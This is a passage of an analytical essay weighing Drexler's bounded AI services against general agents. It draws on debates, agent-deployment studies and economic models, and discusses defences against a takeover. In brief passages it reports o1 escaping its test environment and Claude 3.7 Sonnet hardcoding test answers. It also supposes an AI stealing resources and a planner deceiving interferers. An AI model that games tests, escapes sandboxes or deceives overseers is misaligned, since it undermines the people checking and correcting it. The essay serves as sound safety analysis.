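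This last argument is the most serious for Drexler because it involves a trade-off between performance and safety. He allows that components can be "distinct, yet deeply integrated" in their algorithms and their internal representations. Such integration would recover much of the lost performance, but people could no longer easily read what the components exchange. They would still have some control, because Drexler lists measures that work even on a system nobody understands, such as limiting its size and the information it receives, restarting it from a saved state so that it keeps no memories, and training it for one kind of job. Developers can apply most of these to a large integrated model too. Readable connections can also have commercial value, since they make a product easier to repair and extend. One blogger sympathetic to Drexler made this point but was unwilling to bet that it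 would keep human-controlled services competitive.

The essay is a weaker example. It shows that some jobs need one system to keep the whole subject in view until the job is done, but that system can then stop. Much larger jobs are already divided. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer and steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. Drexler replies that it is hard to see why developers would treat cancer research as one task for one system. Different people and institutions already handle its laboratory work, project management, competing proposals, peer review, clinical practice and regulation. Perhaps research is divided this way only because no human mind could hold all of it, in which case a more capable system might gain from dividing it less. But some divisions exist for other reasons. A regulator is separate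 from a drug company because a company shouldn't judge its own drugs, however capable it is.

Ngo and Shah also disagreed about which history to learn from. Ngo argued that the only known general intelligence is a species of individuals who pursue open-ended goals, and that AI research that relies on vast computing power and partly random search resembles the evolution that produced them. Shah preferred to look at earlier technologies, which had mostly arrived through many small improvements to specialised products. Ngo answered that no earlier technology had been able to do every human task, whether as one agent or as many separate products. Neither history seems a strong guide, since we know of only one case of evolution producing general intelligence and no case of a technology that could do every human task.

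### Whether integrated systems would have long-term goals

Much of this dispute is about whether advanced systems will consist of separate, readable parts or one integrated whole. Shah pointed out that it is a further question whether integrated systems will pursue long-term goals in the way that makes a general agent dangerous. He disagreed with Drexler about integration but was less sure how far they differed on goals, and he thought it reasonable to expect integrated systems to specialise in bounded tasks.

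The two properties can vary independently.

| | Work ends with the task | Work has no end point |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | A hospital's scheduling, billing and record-keeping services | Services that a company links together and leaves running to raise its share value |
| One integrated system | A translator trained end to end | The classic general agent |

End-to-end training affects how a system acquires its abilities, but the system's goals depend more on what the training rewards and what users ask for. An image classifier is integrated and hard to interpret, but it does not plan ahead. Shah observed that the training methods available in 2019 all rewarded results over a limited period, and that it was unclear how to use them to build a system that optimised over the indefinite future.

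Drexler extends his point about the translator to other bounded tasks, arguing that training for efficiency leaves no computation for anything else. He writes that the optimised parts of an AI development system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Shah compared this to building a racing car, which gets faster as engineers remove whatever doesn't add speed.

The argument applies to behaviour that hinders the task more than it helps, but some unwanted behaviour helps a lot. If breaking a rule is the easiest way to get a good score, training for a good score will favour breaking it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. The supplement uses this as evidence that training AI systems to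 be more effective makes them more driven and more like agents. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that limiting a model's goal does not always limit the means it uses. o1 had a bounded goal and pursued it by means its makers had not intended, but nothing in the example suggests that it had any aim beyond its task.

Shah also worried about inner optimisers. Training could produce a system that searches for plans to achieve a goal its makers never chose, because pursuing that goal happened to earn good scores during training. The system might keep pursuing that goal after its task is over. This could happen in small components too, but it is harder to rule out in a large integrated system whose internal workings nobody can read, although integration alone doesn't show that a system has such a goal.

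Ngo sees more danger in the job of coordinating the services. To solve an unfamiliar problem, something has to choose which services to use, combine their work and notice when the plan is failing. This overseer would need to know a lot about the world and be very good at planning. It might also need training on tasks of any length, because complex plans take a long time to carry out. If it had a goal of its own, it would already have every other service available to pursue it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services as well, and Shah said that he would make the same argument. They agreed that the crux is whether such a job can be divided without losing too much. Ngo describes a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

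### Agents that choose what to do and what to learn

Other criticisms start from what users want. People ask for directions because they want to get somewhere, and they would be happier to get there without driving. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues from examples like this that AI systems that act will displace those that only advise. The essay uses "agent" for any system that acts on its own, including many that Drexler would call services.

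The economic argument is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a fraction *h* of a process's time and stays the same, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. For example, if a person checking a trading program accounts for half of its reaction time, faster software can never make the whole system more than twice as fast. Gwern says that profitable high-speed trading firms therefore can't have many people in the process, which makes their mistakes harder to stop. In August 2012, faulty software at one such firm, Knight Capital, lost more than 400 million dollars in under an hour.

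This is a convincing argument for removing people from individual decisions but a weaker one for general agents, because a system can act alone and still have strict limits. Someone who works in high-speed trading wrote that the industry's programs are among the most autonomous in use, but that firms tightly constrain what they can do. A firm can also have people and software work out the strategy together before the market opens, when nobody is in a hurry, and then run a fixed program that responds only to prices.

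Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns better if it can choose what to compute, what to study and what to try. A network can use more computation on the important parts of an input and on hard cases. If it has seen 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat, it can choose more pictures of cats. Suppose a learner has to find the cut-off point on a line where examples change from one type to another. With random examples, it needs roughly a thousand to get the error down to one part in a thousand. If it can pick each example, it needs only ten, because it can test the middle of the remaining range every time.

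Acting helps a system learn even more when useful experience is rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so its movements provide almost no successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess, sees the result and tries again can improve. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because self-play produced positions that were not in the human games.

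Gwern's essay also offers what it calls a trivial proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can and sometimes more, since the agent can choose to only give answers. The essay adds that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Drexler can offer a similar proof that a set of services can do whatever an agent can, because his services include agents for hire. Both proofs follow from definitions, so a company can't use them to decide which product to buy.

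The evidence about learning is strong, but most of it fits the services model. Choosing the next picture to label is a bounded job with a budget. AlphaGo learned by acting, but the finished program's job was also bounded, because each game ended. Shah noted that a services world would get many of the same benefits from separate services for improving AI, though he expected further gains from removing the boundaries between services. Another critic of the essay argued that a model gets most of its intelligence from training on large fixed collections of data, and that developers can add the ability to act afterwards. Gwern partly agrees, calling reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

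The learning argument does support a general agent when a system has to learn over a long period from its own unusual situation. A company that enters a new market may not find out for years whether it was a good idea. Pooling the experience of many copies works well for self-driving cars, because thousands of them meet similar junctions every day, but less well for corporate strategy, because each company's circumstances are largely its own. In such cases, a system that learned while running the business might do better than one that relied on updates from its makers.

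In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered AI agents that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and military strategy. He gave a 65% chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 and, if so, an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build and deploy them. His reasons for expecting these incentives were that planning is useful for many tasks, that the most efficient ways of building AI might involve agents, and that planning might emerge without anyone asking for it. These are one careful person's judgements, and they conflict with Drexler's view less directly than they seem to, because Carlsmith's definition doesn't require an open-ended goal. A military planning service that helps to win one campaign and then stops could meet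 that definition.

### How companies could drop human approval

A company could also end up with a general agent without intending to. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep her. The separate systems merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and the owners may give it a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

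Drexler nevertheless expects leaders to keep control of strategy. In tactics, he argues, speed often decides the result, so people will let AI control missile defences and fast trades rather than lose. In strategy, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. A strategy chosen slowly can still allow a fast response. The United States has planned its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. Even in an emergency, Drexler says, a leader could glance at a list of good options and pick one by instinct. Leaders who handed over increasingly high-level decisions would take on more risk for less and less benefit, so he expects them to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

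Waiting for a person's approval matters less in drug development than in fast trading. Suppose a company takes three years, or about 750 working days, to develop a drug, and a person has to approve 200 decisions along the way. If each approval takes an hour and all other work waits, the approvals add 25 eight-hour days, or about 3%. They could save as much time as they take by preventing one programme in 30 from having to start over. Approving a trade might take only ten seconds, but if a rival's program reacts in a thousandth of a second, the trade is lost.

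Some of the approvals for the drug are also required by law. Drexler points out that laws and institutional rules require human oversight of clinical trials, so oversight is part of developing a drug. A developer who left it out would save 25 days but be unable to sell the drug.

The 3% depends on the rest of the work being slow, and AI services should make much of that work faster. In the table, the 200 approvals stay the same while the rest of the work gets faster.

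| Time for other work | Time for approvals | Total | Approvals as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 days | 25 days | 775 days | 3% |
| 75 days | 25 days | 100 days | 25% |
| 7.5 days | 25 days | 32.5 days | 77% |

A real drug programme could probably not reach the last row, because clinical trials have to wait for patients to respond, but software development might. As the services improve, a company gains more by approving less, because the time spent on approval, which managers once ignored, becomes the largest delay in the project.

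People can also keep giving approvals after those approvals have lost their value. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players could do very well by choosing among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, people increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square, and eventually they contributed little beyond preparing opening moves. Gwern sees signs of a similar pattern in American drone warfare, where the air force has struggled to find enough pilots and heavy workloads make human control a formality.

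Chess is an imperfect comparison because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A chief executive's job includes deciding what the company should try to achieve, and a system that is better at reaching a goal isn't necessarily better at choosing one. Shah expected people to stay in charge of most important decisions for a long time. He pictured them using AI advice the way he used a navigation app, which he nearly always followed while checking that it didn't send him down a closed road. This would not slow them much, since the AI would do most of the thinking. Ngo replied that such an AI is effectively the chief executive and the people checking it are the board. Shah answered that people have considerable control over chief executives. They do, though a board that knows much less than its chief executive often notices problems late.

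Drexler's argument allows for this drift. He expects leaders to keep control "absent high confidence" that AI systems will choose as people would want. Leaders will gain that confidence in a system that has given good advice for several years, whether or not the system deserves it. Drexler also suggests that leaders could approve strategies with great flexibility for extraordinary circumstances. This would let them respond quickly, but the AI would then make the unusual decisions, which people would most want to check.

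Companies already delegate this way as they grow. The blogger who was sympathetic to Drexler imagined starting a pizza business in which he made every decision and the cooks followed his recipe exactly. He could run a company of a few hundred people like this, but with thousands he would have to let employees decide how to balance taste against health. To own businesses in several industries, he would stop managing them, invest in many companies, and reward those that increased their expected profits. He would end up supporting organisations with open-ended goals, although he only wanted to save himself work.

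A very small change could make a set of AI services act like a general agent. Suppose one service studies the market, another chooses products, a third spends the money, and a fourth reports the results back to the service that chooses. If a manager has to approve each purchase, every round waits for her decision. If the company removes that step, the services keep going round after round and together pursue profit indefinitely, even though each one is still bounded. The research Drexler wants into unplanned agent-like behaviour would help a company that wished to prevent this, but a company that profited from the behaviour would have little reason to use the research.

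### Ordinary profit and an advantage over rivals

For a company that only wants to make a good profit, Drexler's reply holds up well in work that is slow and divisible and where mistakes are serious. A drug company that used services and kept its 200 approvals would earn nearly as much as one run by an agent. It could also more easily show a regulator what it had done, and it would have someone who could stop the programme if it went wrong. A one-off gain of 3% would not justify much extra risk of disaster.

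Competition can make the same 3% matter more. Suppose two equally good companies are racing to patent the same drug, and only the first to finish gets the patent. Luck makes each one's finishing time vary by about 100 working days in either direction. If one company drops its approvals and saves 25 days, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 57%. If the patent is worth $1 billion, the increase is worth about $70 million. The other company has the same reason to drop its approvals, and if both do, each is back at 50% but without the checks. Either company might drop its approvals because it thinks its rival might, even if it doesn't believe an agent does better work.

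Drexler's claim that competition does not in itself call for general agents is weakest when only the winner is paid. A small difference in speed or quality can then be worth a great deal, and the arguments from integration and human delay both suggest that a general agent would sometimes have such an advantage. A builder who hopes to seize power before others can prepare has a separate motive, which doesn't require the agent to be better at ordinary work.

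The advantages the critics identify come from integration, acting without waiting, and choosing what to learn. A company could get all of these from a system that stops when its task is done, and would usually prefer such a system. The critics give much less reason to think that anyone gains from a system with no stopping point. Drexler writes that it is hard to find bounded human goals that something other than services would achieve more easily, and he explicitly excludes goals that aim to optimise the world as a whole. The goals of ordinary companies fall between these two kinds. Making next year's profit is a bounded goal, but shareholders expect the company to keep making profits for as long as it exists, and the owner of an AI system that is good at this would have little reason to tell it to stop.

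## What has been built since 2019: services, agents or both

An early reviewer who liked Drexler's report proposed a test of whether events were proving it wrong. If AI developers had to give their systems broad goals to compete, the services model would be in trouble, and people should treat the change as a fire alarm. He contrasted a program that waits for a command, delivers a result and returns to its earlier state with one designed to maximise a company's share price. He admitted that the contrast blurs once a program has a memory, but expected developers to agree on the cases that matter.

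The alarm goes off only if developers adopt broad goals because rivals would otherwise beat them. A hobbyist who tells an agent to destroy humanity for fun doesn't set it off, and neither does a system that can do many tasks but stops when each is done. The second case matters because the first big change after 2019 was in what a single system could do.

### One model behind many services

A month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. GPT-2's successors changed how companies make AI products. A developer now trains one large general model, a foundation model, at great expense. Anyone with access can then adapt it to a job with a little extra training (fine-tuning) or written instructions (a prompt).

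One critic argued in 2023 that Drexler's report had missed this and gave the impression that developers would train a separate model for each task with as little computing power as possible, so automation would spread slowly from cheap tasks to expensive ones. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task costs $1 trillion, the same as training a separate model for it. Ten tasks cost about $1.01 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Once the general model exists, the economy can go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything.

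The critic also expected only a few firms to supply the best models, because a firm that used a hundredth of the leader's computing power would sell almost nothing. Specialised systems would survive because large models are expensive to run. A company would shrink a model used only for translation, but it might want an AI chief executive to be as general as possible. Most of the important systems would be derived from a few models, so a flaw in one of those models could appear throughout the economy. However, a handful of suppliers would also be easier to control.

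One of Drexler's arguments for services is that engineers can have independent systems check one another's work. This argument is weaker when the systems are adapted from the same model, because the checker may miss the same mistakes as the worker.

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023 and wrote that its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were far from anything he had anticipated. He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but one technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He argued that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt a general model to a narrow role. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer, and he counted bragging rights among the bad reasons for building one.

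He also conceded that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services, and that they suggested general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. He still considered it likely that someone would build them.

Drexler is right that one model can provide many services, since a service is defined by its job. But part of his 2019 case for safety was that an efficient translator would be unable to do anything except translate. A general model instructed to translate keeps its other abilities, and different instructions can elicit them. Drexler acknowledged this, noting that a language model can play the part of an AI that does a bounded job or one that plans to conquer the world, depending on the prompt.

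He was somewhat reassured that these models learn about the world mostly by predicting text, which made him less worried about training systems through long experience of acting in the world. This is less reassuring now that developers also train their models by trial and error on practical tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers.

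### Fixed workflows and agents that plan

A developer who has a general model still has to decide how much control to give it. In a fixed workflow, the developer sets the order of the steps beforehand and uses the model for some of them. In an agent loop, the model chooses each step based on the result of the last. Fixed workflows are closer to what Drexler described, since people can read the plan and inspect what passes between the parts.

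Fixed workflows did well early on. In 2024 the Agentless system repaired software bugs in three set stages: finding the faulty code, changing it and checking the change. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this worked better than letting an agent plan its own repairs. Models have since become much better at planning, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

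*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison and covers a wider range of work, with 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine and scheduling. It tested fixed workflows against an agent loop that had the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but chose its own steps. The workflows scored 64% on average and cost $0.70 per 100 examples, against 56% and $1.66 for the agent. A single call to the model with no tools scored 47% and cost $0.44.

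The workflows did better on 12 tasks and the agent on seven. The gap was largest on questions that needed calculations from financial data, where the workflow scored 75% and the agent 32%. On working out taxes, the workflow scored 50% and the agent 15%. The agent did slightly better at customer service for a shop, with 56% against 52%, perhaps because conversations are hard to plan in advance.

The comparison favours workflows in that the researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning them, while the agent had a default prompt. If tuning one workflow cost $5,000 in labour, the saving of $0.96 per 100 examples would cover that only after about 520,000 examples. A company with a small or changing task might sensibly skip the engineering and pay more for each run of an agent.

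Kumar and colleagues also had a stronger model write and revise the workflows. On eight of the tasks, hand-built workflows averaged 55% and the best automatic method averaged 76%, although the researchers picked the best version from several rounds, which slightly inflates the result. This is a small working example of Drexler's service that makes services, since a powerful system designs a cheaper one and then plays no part in running it. On three tasks, however, the automatic methods produced ordinary code, sometimes hundreds of steps long, that never used the tools the researchers had supplied. Most of this code worked well on new examples, but it bypassed the steps people had meant to inspect.

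The same approach is in commercial use. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes an organisation that let agents work out how to handle recurring problems, then turned the methods that kept working into fixed programs. Over eight months, costs fell by more than 70% while the volume of work doubled. There was no control group, so other changes may explain some of the saving. The method also helps less with problems that never recur.

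Fixed programs are also cheaper when the work is routine. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compares a conventional script with an autonomous agent at processing reports from one healthcare web portal. They were equally reliable, but the agent cost about 19 cents a report and the script 3 cents. The test did not cover portals that change often, where an agent's ability to adapt would be more useful.

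Agents do better when they can test their own work. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026), an agent that could check a proposed repair and try again did better than a single call to the same model. With another model, using the agent instead of a single call raised the cost of a task from about 3 cents to 13 cents. Most of the benefit came within 20 steps, and allowing 30 brought no further improvement. A company could therefore strictly limit such an agent's steps and lose very little performance.

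These studies suggest that agents are most useful while people are still working out how to do a job, and that fixed workflows are most useful once they know how. This fits the services model well for recurring work, but less well for work that is always new, such as research or running a company, where Drexler's critics expected agents to win.

### One agent or a team

Ngo and Shah argued that dividing a job among services loses something, because each service has information about only part of it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this claim by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. The members of a team worked separately, discussed the problem as equals, reported to a coordinator, or combined the last two. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and gave each team the same tools, instructions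 and total computing budget as the single agent.

The table gives the share of tasks completed on five of the six benchmarks, averaged over the models.

| Work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Ordinary office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

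Across all six benchmarks, the average team did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied widely by task. Teams did well at financial analysis because one member could study a company's official filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations. They did worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft because each step depends on the one before. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team's coordinator assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent.

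Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already completed more than about 45% of the tasks. If this pattern holds, better models will make it less useful to divide any given task among agents, as Shah predicted, although companies may respond by attempting harder tasks. The pattern is uncertain because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in results, and the software benchmark used 20 tasks for each combination.

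These results support Ngo on work whose parts depend closely on one another and Drexler on work that divides naturally. They provide little evidence about the danger that most worried Drexler, because every system had a task with an end. Kim and colleagues did not test a fixed workflow, so the results also don't show whether a team with a human-designed plan would have done better.

### What companies have put to work

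AI companies have tried to sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?* lists some of their promises from 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents". The supplement attributes this push to ordinary business reasons, since users want agents and investors are excited about them.

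Customers used the agents more cautiously. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who built agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or on trial. Of the builders who had compared an agent with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent. But 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 teams interviewed used a structured workflow. The builders gave up some capability to keep control because reliability was their biggest difficulty.

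Nearly all the systems had human users, and just over half served the company's own staff. One prepared requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, and another helped engineers sort through incidents. Two-thirds of the builders could wait minutes or longer for a result. The teams interviewed said that an agent that took minutes could still be ten times faster than the people who had done the job before. A human check is a small burden in that situation, as it was in the drug company example.

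The interviews also fit the 2023 critic's prediction about shared ancestors. Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed commercial models, and ten mentioned Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's models. Many separate services therefore ran on models from a few companies.

Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and looked at systems that had reached users, so the 83% leaves out many people who tried agents and gave up. They also finished collecting data in November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so companies may now let agents run much longer before checking them. The survey is better evidence of why companies limited their agents than of how strict the limits are in late 2026. Some of those reasons will weaken as agents become more reliable, since a company that checks every ten steps to catch mistakes has less reason to check once mistakes are rare.

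### The price of keeping AI as a tool

If autonomy made an economy much richer, limits like these would be expensive to keep. Sytsma (2025) tries to estimate the cost in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND. He compares a "Tool World", where AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them and copy itself.

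In Tool World, the economy's output is

*Y* = *K*^α (*A* × *L*)^(1 − α)

where *K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of human workers, and α is 0.35, a standard estimate of capital's share of income. In Agent World, *L* becomes *L* + ω*N*, where *N* is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of workers that each one can replace. If agents did as much work as the entire human workforce, output would immediately rise by about 57%, since 2 to the power of 0.65 is 1.57. The larger effect comes through technology, because agents also do research and so make *A* grow faster.

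Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045 with different guesses about unknown quantities. For example, he guessed that an agent could do the production work of one to ten people and the research of one to 20. He assumed that agents are safe and do what people want, that workers who lose their jobs cause no disruption, and that countries don't compete.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year |
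|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, though a few simulations with explosive growth pull this average up. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy is about 1.7 times as large. In about 2% of the simulations, Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World because agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

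Sytsma then estimates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of output at the 2025 level to make up for the lost growth, depending on how much a planner dislikes risk. The most cautious planner gives the lowest figure because the rare simulations with very fast growth matter least to them. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the range rises to 2.4 to 7.7 years of output.

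Sytsma considers the lower threshold fairly modest, since a catastrophe could cost far more. Suppose a planner values everything a catastrophe would destroy at 100 years of output. Giving up between 1.2 and 2.8 years of output would then be worthwhile for society as a whole if it cut the chance of catastrophe by at least the same number of percentage points. The calculation is different for a single company or country, which keeps much of the gain from going ahead while everyone shares the risk. Sytsma also estimates that bringing forward the date when agents can copy themselves by one year would be worth about 60% of a year's output.

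These figures overstate how much growth Drexler's plan would give up, because his services world is not Tool World. Drexler expects services to automate every human task, including AI research, and such services would count as agents in Sytsma's equations. Those equations don't require an agent to have an open-ended goal or to choose its own next job. The gap of 3.8 percentage points is therefore an estimate of the extra growth from replacing human labour, and a world of bounded services could have most of that growth.

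Human oversight would still slow growth. In the simulations, growth takes off only when AI makes up at least 90% of the research workforce, and shares between 10% and 50% add little. This is partly because the same favorable assumptions, such as cheap agents, produce both a high AI share and fast growth. Still, it seems right that a services world that kept people in most research decisions would grow more like Tool World. There would then be economic pressure to cut human approvals long before there was pressure to give AI systems open-ended goals.

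### How much of a general agent exists

Breadth is the most fully achieved of the five features of a general agent. A single model can now do many of the jobs that Drexler expected separate systems to do, although Kumar and colleagues found large differences in how well one model handled different tasks.

AI systems can now work over long horizons to some extent. *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites the research organisation METR, which has found exponential growth in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Horizons in everyday use have been shorter than the best systems could manage, because companies kept intervening. Memory that lasts between jobs is also spreading, and the 2019 reviewer foresaw a commercial reason for it. He thought the makers of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa would want them to adapt to each customer over time, and might give them long-term goals to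 achieve this.

Agents routinely show limited initiative by choosing their own steps, but they choose their next job much less often. At the companies Pan and colleagues studied, people mostly decided what the agents should do. OpenClaw, however, shows that it is easy to let agents choose their next job and that many people want this.

Self-modification has so far been closer to Drexler's picture than to the classic one. Developers usually keep a released model fixed and train a successor separately. In July 2025, though, two OpenAI researchers said they had used the company's latest agent to train a better version of itself. *Progressive Crystallization* describes another form of self-modification, in which the successful methods of an organisation's agents became part of its system without anyone rewriting them, although people reviewed the final programs.

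Open-ended goals are the feature with the least commercial success. Users can give an agent such a goal, as ChaosGPT's owner did, and agents have sometimes gone well beyond a bounded instruction. But the companies in these studies bought agents to process claims, answer customers or repair software, and the performance comparisons all used tasks that end. None of this evidence shows a developer losing customers because its system stopped when the job was done.

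The warning sign in the reviewer's test has not appeared. Competition has forced developers to offer agents, but not to give them broad goals. This supports Drexler's claim about incentives more than many of his critics expected, though the evidence comes mostly from 2025 and from companies willing to talk about their systems. A survey like this one would miss an AI company that gave its own internal systems broader goals.

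The test is also less useful as a warning than it seemed in 2019. The reviewer assumed that the public could not assemble a general agent from the services on sale, and that broad goals would visibly change how developers built their systems. Someone who wants a general agent can now buy most of one and add the open-ended goal themselves, so a customer could still create one even if commercial demand for such goals stayed weak.

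## Could AI services defend the world against a general agent?

In his second reply to the objection, Drexler accepts that somebody will probably build a general agent, but denies that the result must be a disaster. He argues that a world that already has superintelligent-level services could use them to prepare for a later general agent and contain it. If he is right, the fourth premise of the objection is false, and it matters much less whether the other three are true.

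### Ability and dominance

Drexler expects that by the time somebody built a superintelligent-level agent, other people would have superintelligent-level services to advise them and run their security. Any method that let a program improve itself would also speed up ordinary AI research, and he thinks developers would use it there first. In the classic story, by contrast, a general agent improves itself until it is far beyond human ability, and people have nothing of comparable strength to help them.

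In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described "superpowers" that an AI might have, such as hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation. By his definition, an agent has the hacking superpower only if it is much better at hacking than the rest of civilisation put together, so only one agent can have it at a time. Drexler warns against confusing superpowers with what he calls supercapabilities, which are abilities far beyond today's. A machine gun would have decided most medieval battles, but it gives little advantage when both armies have thousands.

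So an agent could be far cleverer than any person and still be stoppable. But this doesn't show that the first agent's lead will be small. Drexler writes that automated AI research could open a large gap between the leader and the runner-up, which could give the leader a decisive advantage. His defence depends on a balance of abilities that people would have to create.

### The four steps

Drexler sketches how people could prepare.

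1. Services compete in design contests. Some invent attacks and others invent defences, in simulations that make the physics unrealistically kind to the attacker and give the defender far more resources.
2. The defenders build the winning designs before any threat exists, with more equipment and computing power than the contests suggest they need.
3. Surveillance collects enough information to put an upper limit on what any untrustworthy actor could physically do.
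4. Security systems use ample resources to stop threats.

Suppose people fear that a general agent will disable a country's electricity supply. In the contests, the attacking services might find that the worst attacks destroy equipment that takes a year to replace. The defending services propose spare parts, stronger buildings and faster repairs, and discard any defences the attackers can still beat. The country installs the best combination. It then tracks the vehicles, drones and explosives that anyone could bring near the sites, and intervenes if the total approaches what the defences can withstand.

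The defenders in this example need to know what the agent could do, which depends on the materials and machines it controls, but they don't need to know what it wants. Drexler says the plan therefore doesn't require anyone to have worked out how to give a general agent the right goals.

The physical focus leaves some gaps. A limit on explosives doesn't help if the agent persuades an operator to switch off the power. On hacking, Drexler notes that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security. In *AI Prospects*, a later series of essays, he also asks what would follow if people could produce flawless software easily, quickly and at scale. That would prevent a great many attacks, but a proof about a program's code doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password.

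### Why would anyone wait?

The four steps take time, and Drexler assumes there will be a period of "unopposed preparation". Wei Dai asked where this period would come from. If services can do any task, then as soon as they are good enough, a builder can use them to design a general agent or connect several of them to make one. Drexler had argued only that strong services can come before strong agents, and Dai thought the gap might be too short to matter in practice.

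Drexler expects people to hold off on building a general agent because he thinks it offers no compelling value. Dai pointed out that the plan itself creates a motive to build one. If takeovers will become impossible once the world has prepared, anyone who wants to take over has a reason to act before then, even if the agent is no better than services at curing diseases or running companies.

Shah guessed Drexler would answer that the agent would not be much more capable than the services everyone else had, so being first to build one would not allow anyone to take over the world. Shah added that somebody might try to take over using services alone and might succeed, but he read Drexler as arguing about accidents rather than malicious use. Dai found this hard to reconcile with Drexler's report, because if a general agent were no more dangerous than criminals with good services, ordinary police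 and armies could deal with both, and Drexler would have had no reason to describe a special defence. Shah thought Drexler had included it for readers who believed that agents would outperform services, as people like Shah kept insisting.

Shah's own reason to expect a delay was that he doubted existing training methods could produce a very long-term planner. Joining bounded services together seemed easier to him. One service could think for an hour and produce a plan, and another could carry out the next step. Together they could work on a task of any length, although neither would have a reason to acquire resources for itself.

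Dai asked what would happen if someone told the planning service to cure cancer. The service would stop after an hour, but its plan might involve deceiving anyone who could interfere, or even causing human extinction. A person who read the plan could reject it, but a builder in a hurry would remove that person and the part of the system that made plans readable, and send the plans straight to the machines. Drexler's services include long-term strategic planning, so the builder could use the capability that Shah thought was missing.

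Shah admitted that he had put his point wrongly, and said the dangerous subgoals would be in the plan, "one level up" from the service that wrote it. He still felt this made them easier to deal with, because people could read the plan or compare it with a model of what humans approve of. He thought such checks might become standard practice if they required few resources. He agreed that the delay was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone. He listed the parts of the report that might support a delay, but Dai found that most supported only the claim that agents would not come before services. The exception was Drexler's claim that it is complicated to combine every ability in one self-modifying program, and Dai didn't see why connecting a planner to an executor should be complicated.

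Dai seems to have been right about the timing. Auto-GPT was clumsy, but it supports him to some extent because it shows that people try to turn a strong model into an agent almost immediately.

Shah's first answer holds up better. If a general agent arrives at the same time as equally strong services, nobody has had time to prepare, but the agent is not the only system with its level of ability. Drexler therefore has two possible defences, one based on preparation and the other on the defenders having more resources.

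### The preparation period

Defences against a general agent will be ready in time only if the preparation period, *P*, is longer than the time defenders need, *D*. *P* runs from the first very strong services to the first comparable general agent. *D* starts when defenders get those services and covers designing, approving, building and installing the defences.

The table gives two cases. All the numbers are invented.

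| Months | Slow builder | Fast builder |
|---|---|---|
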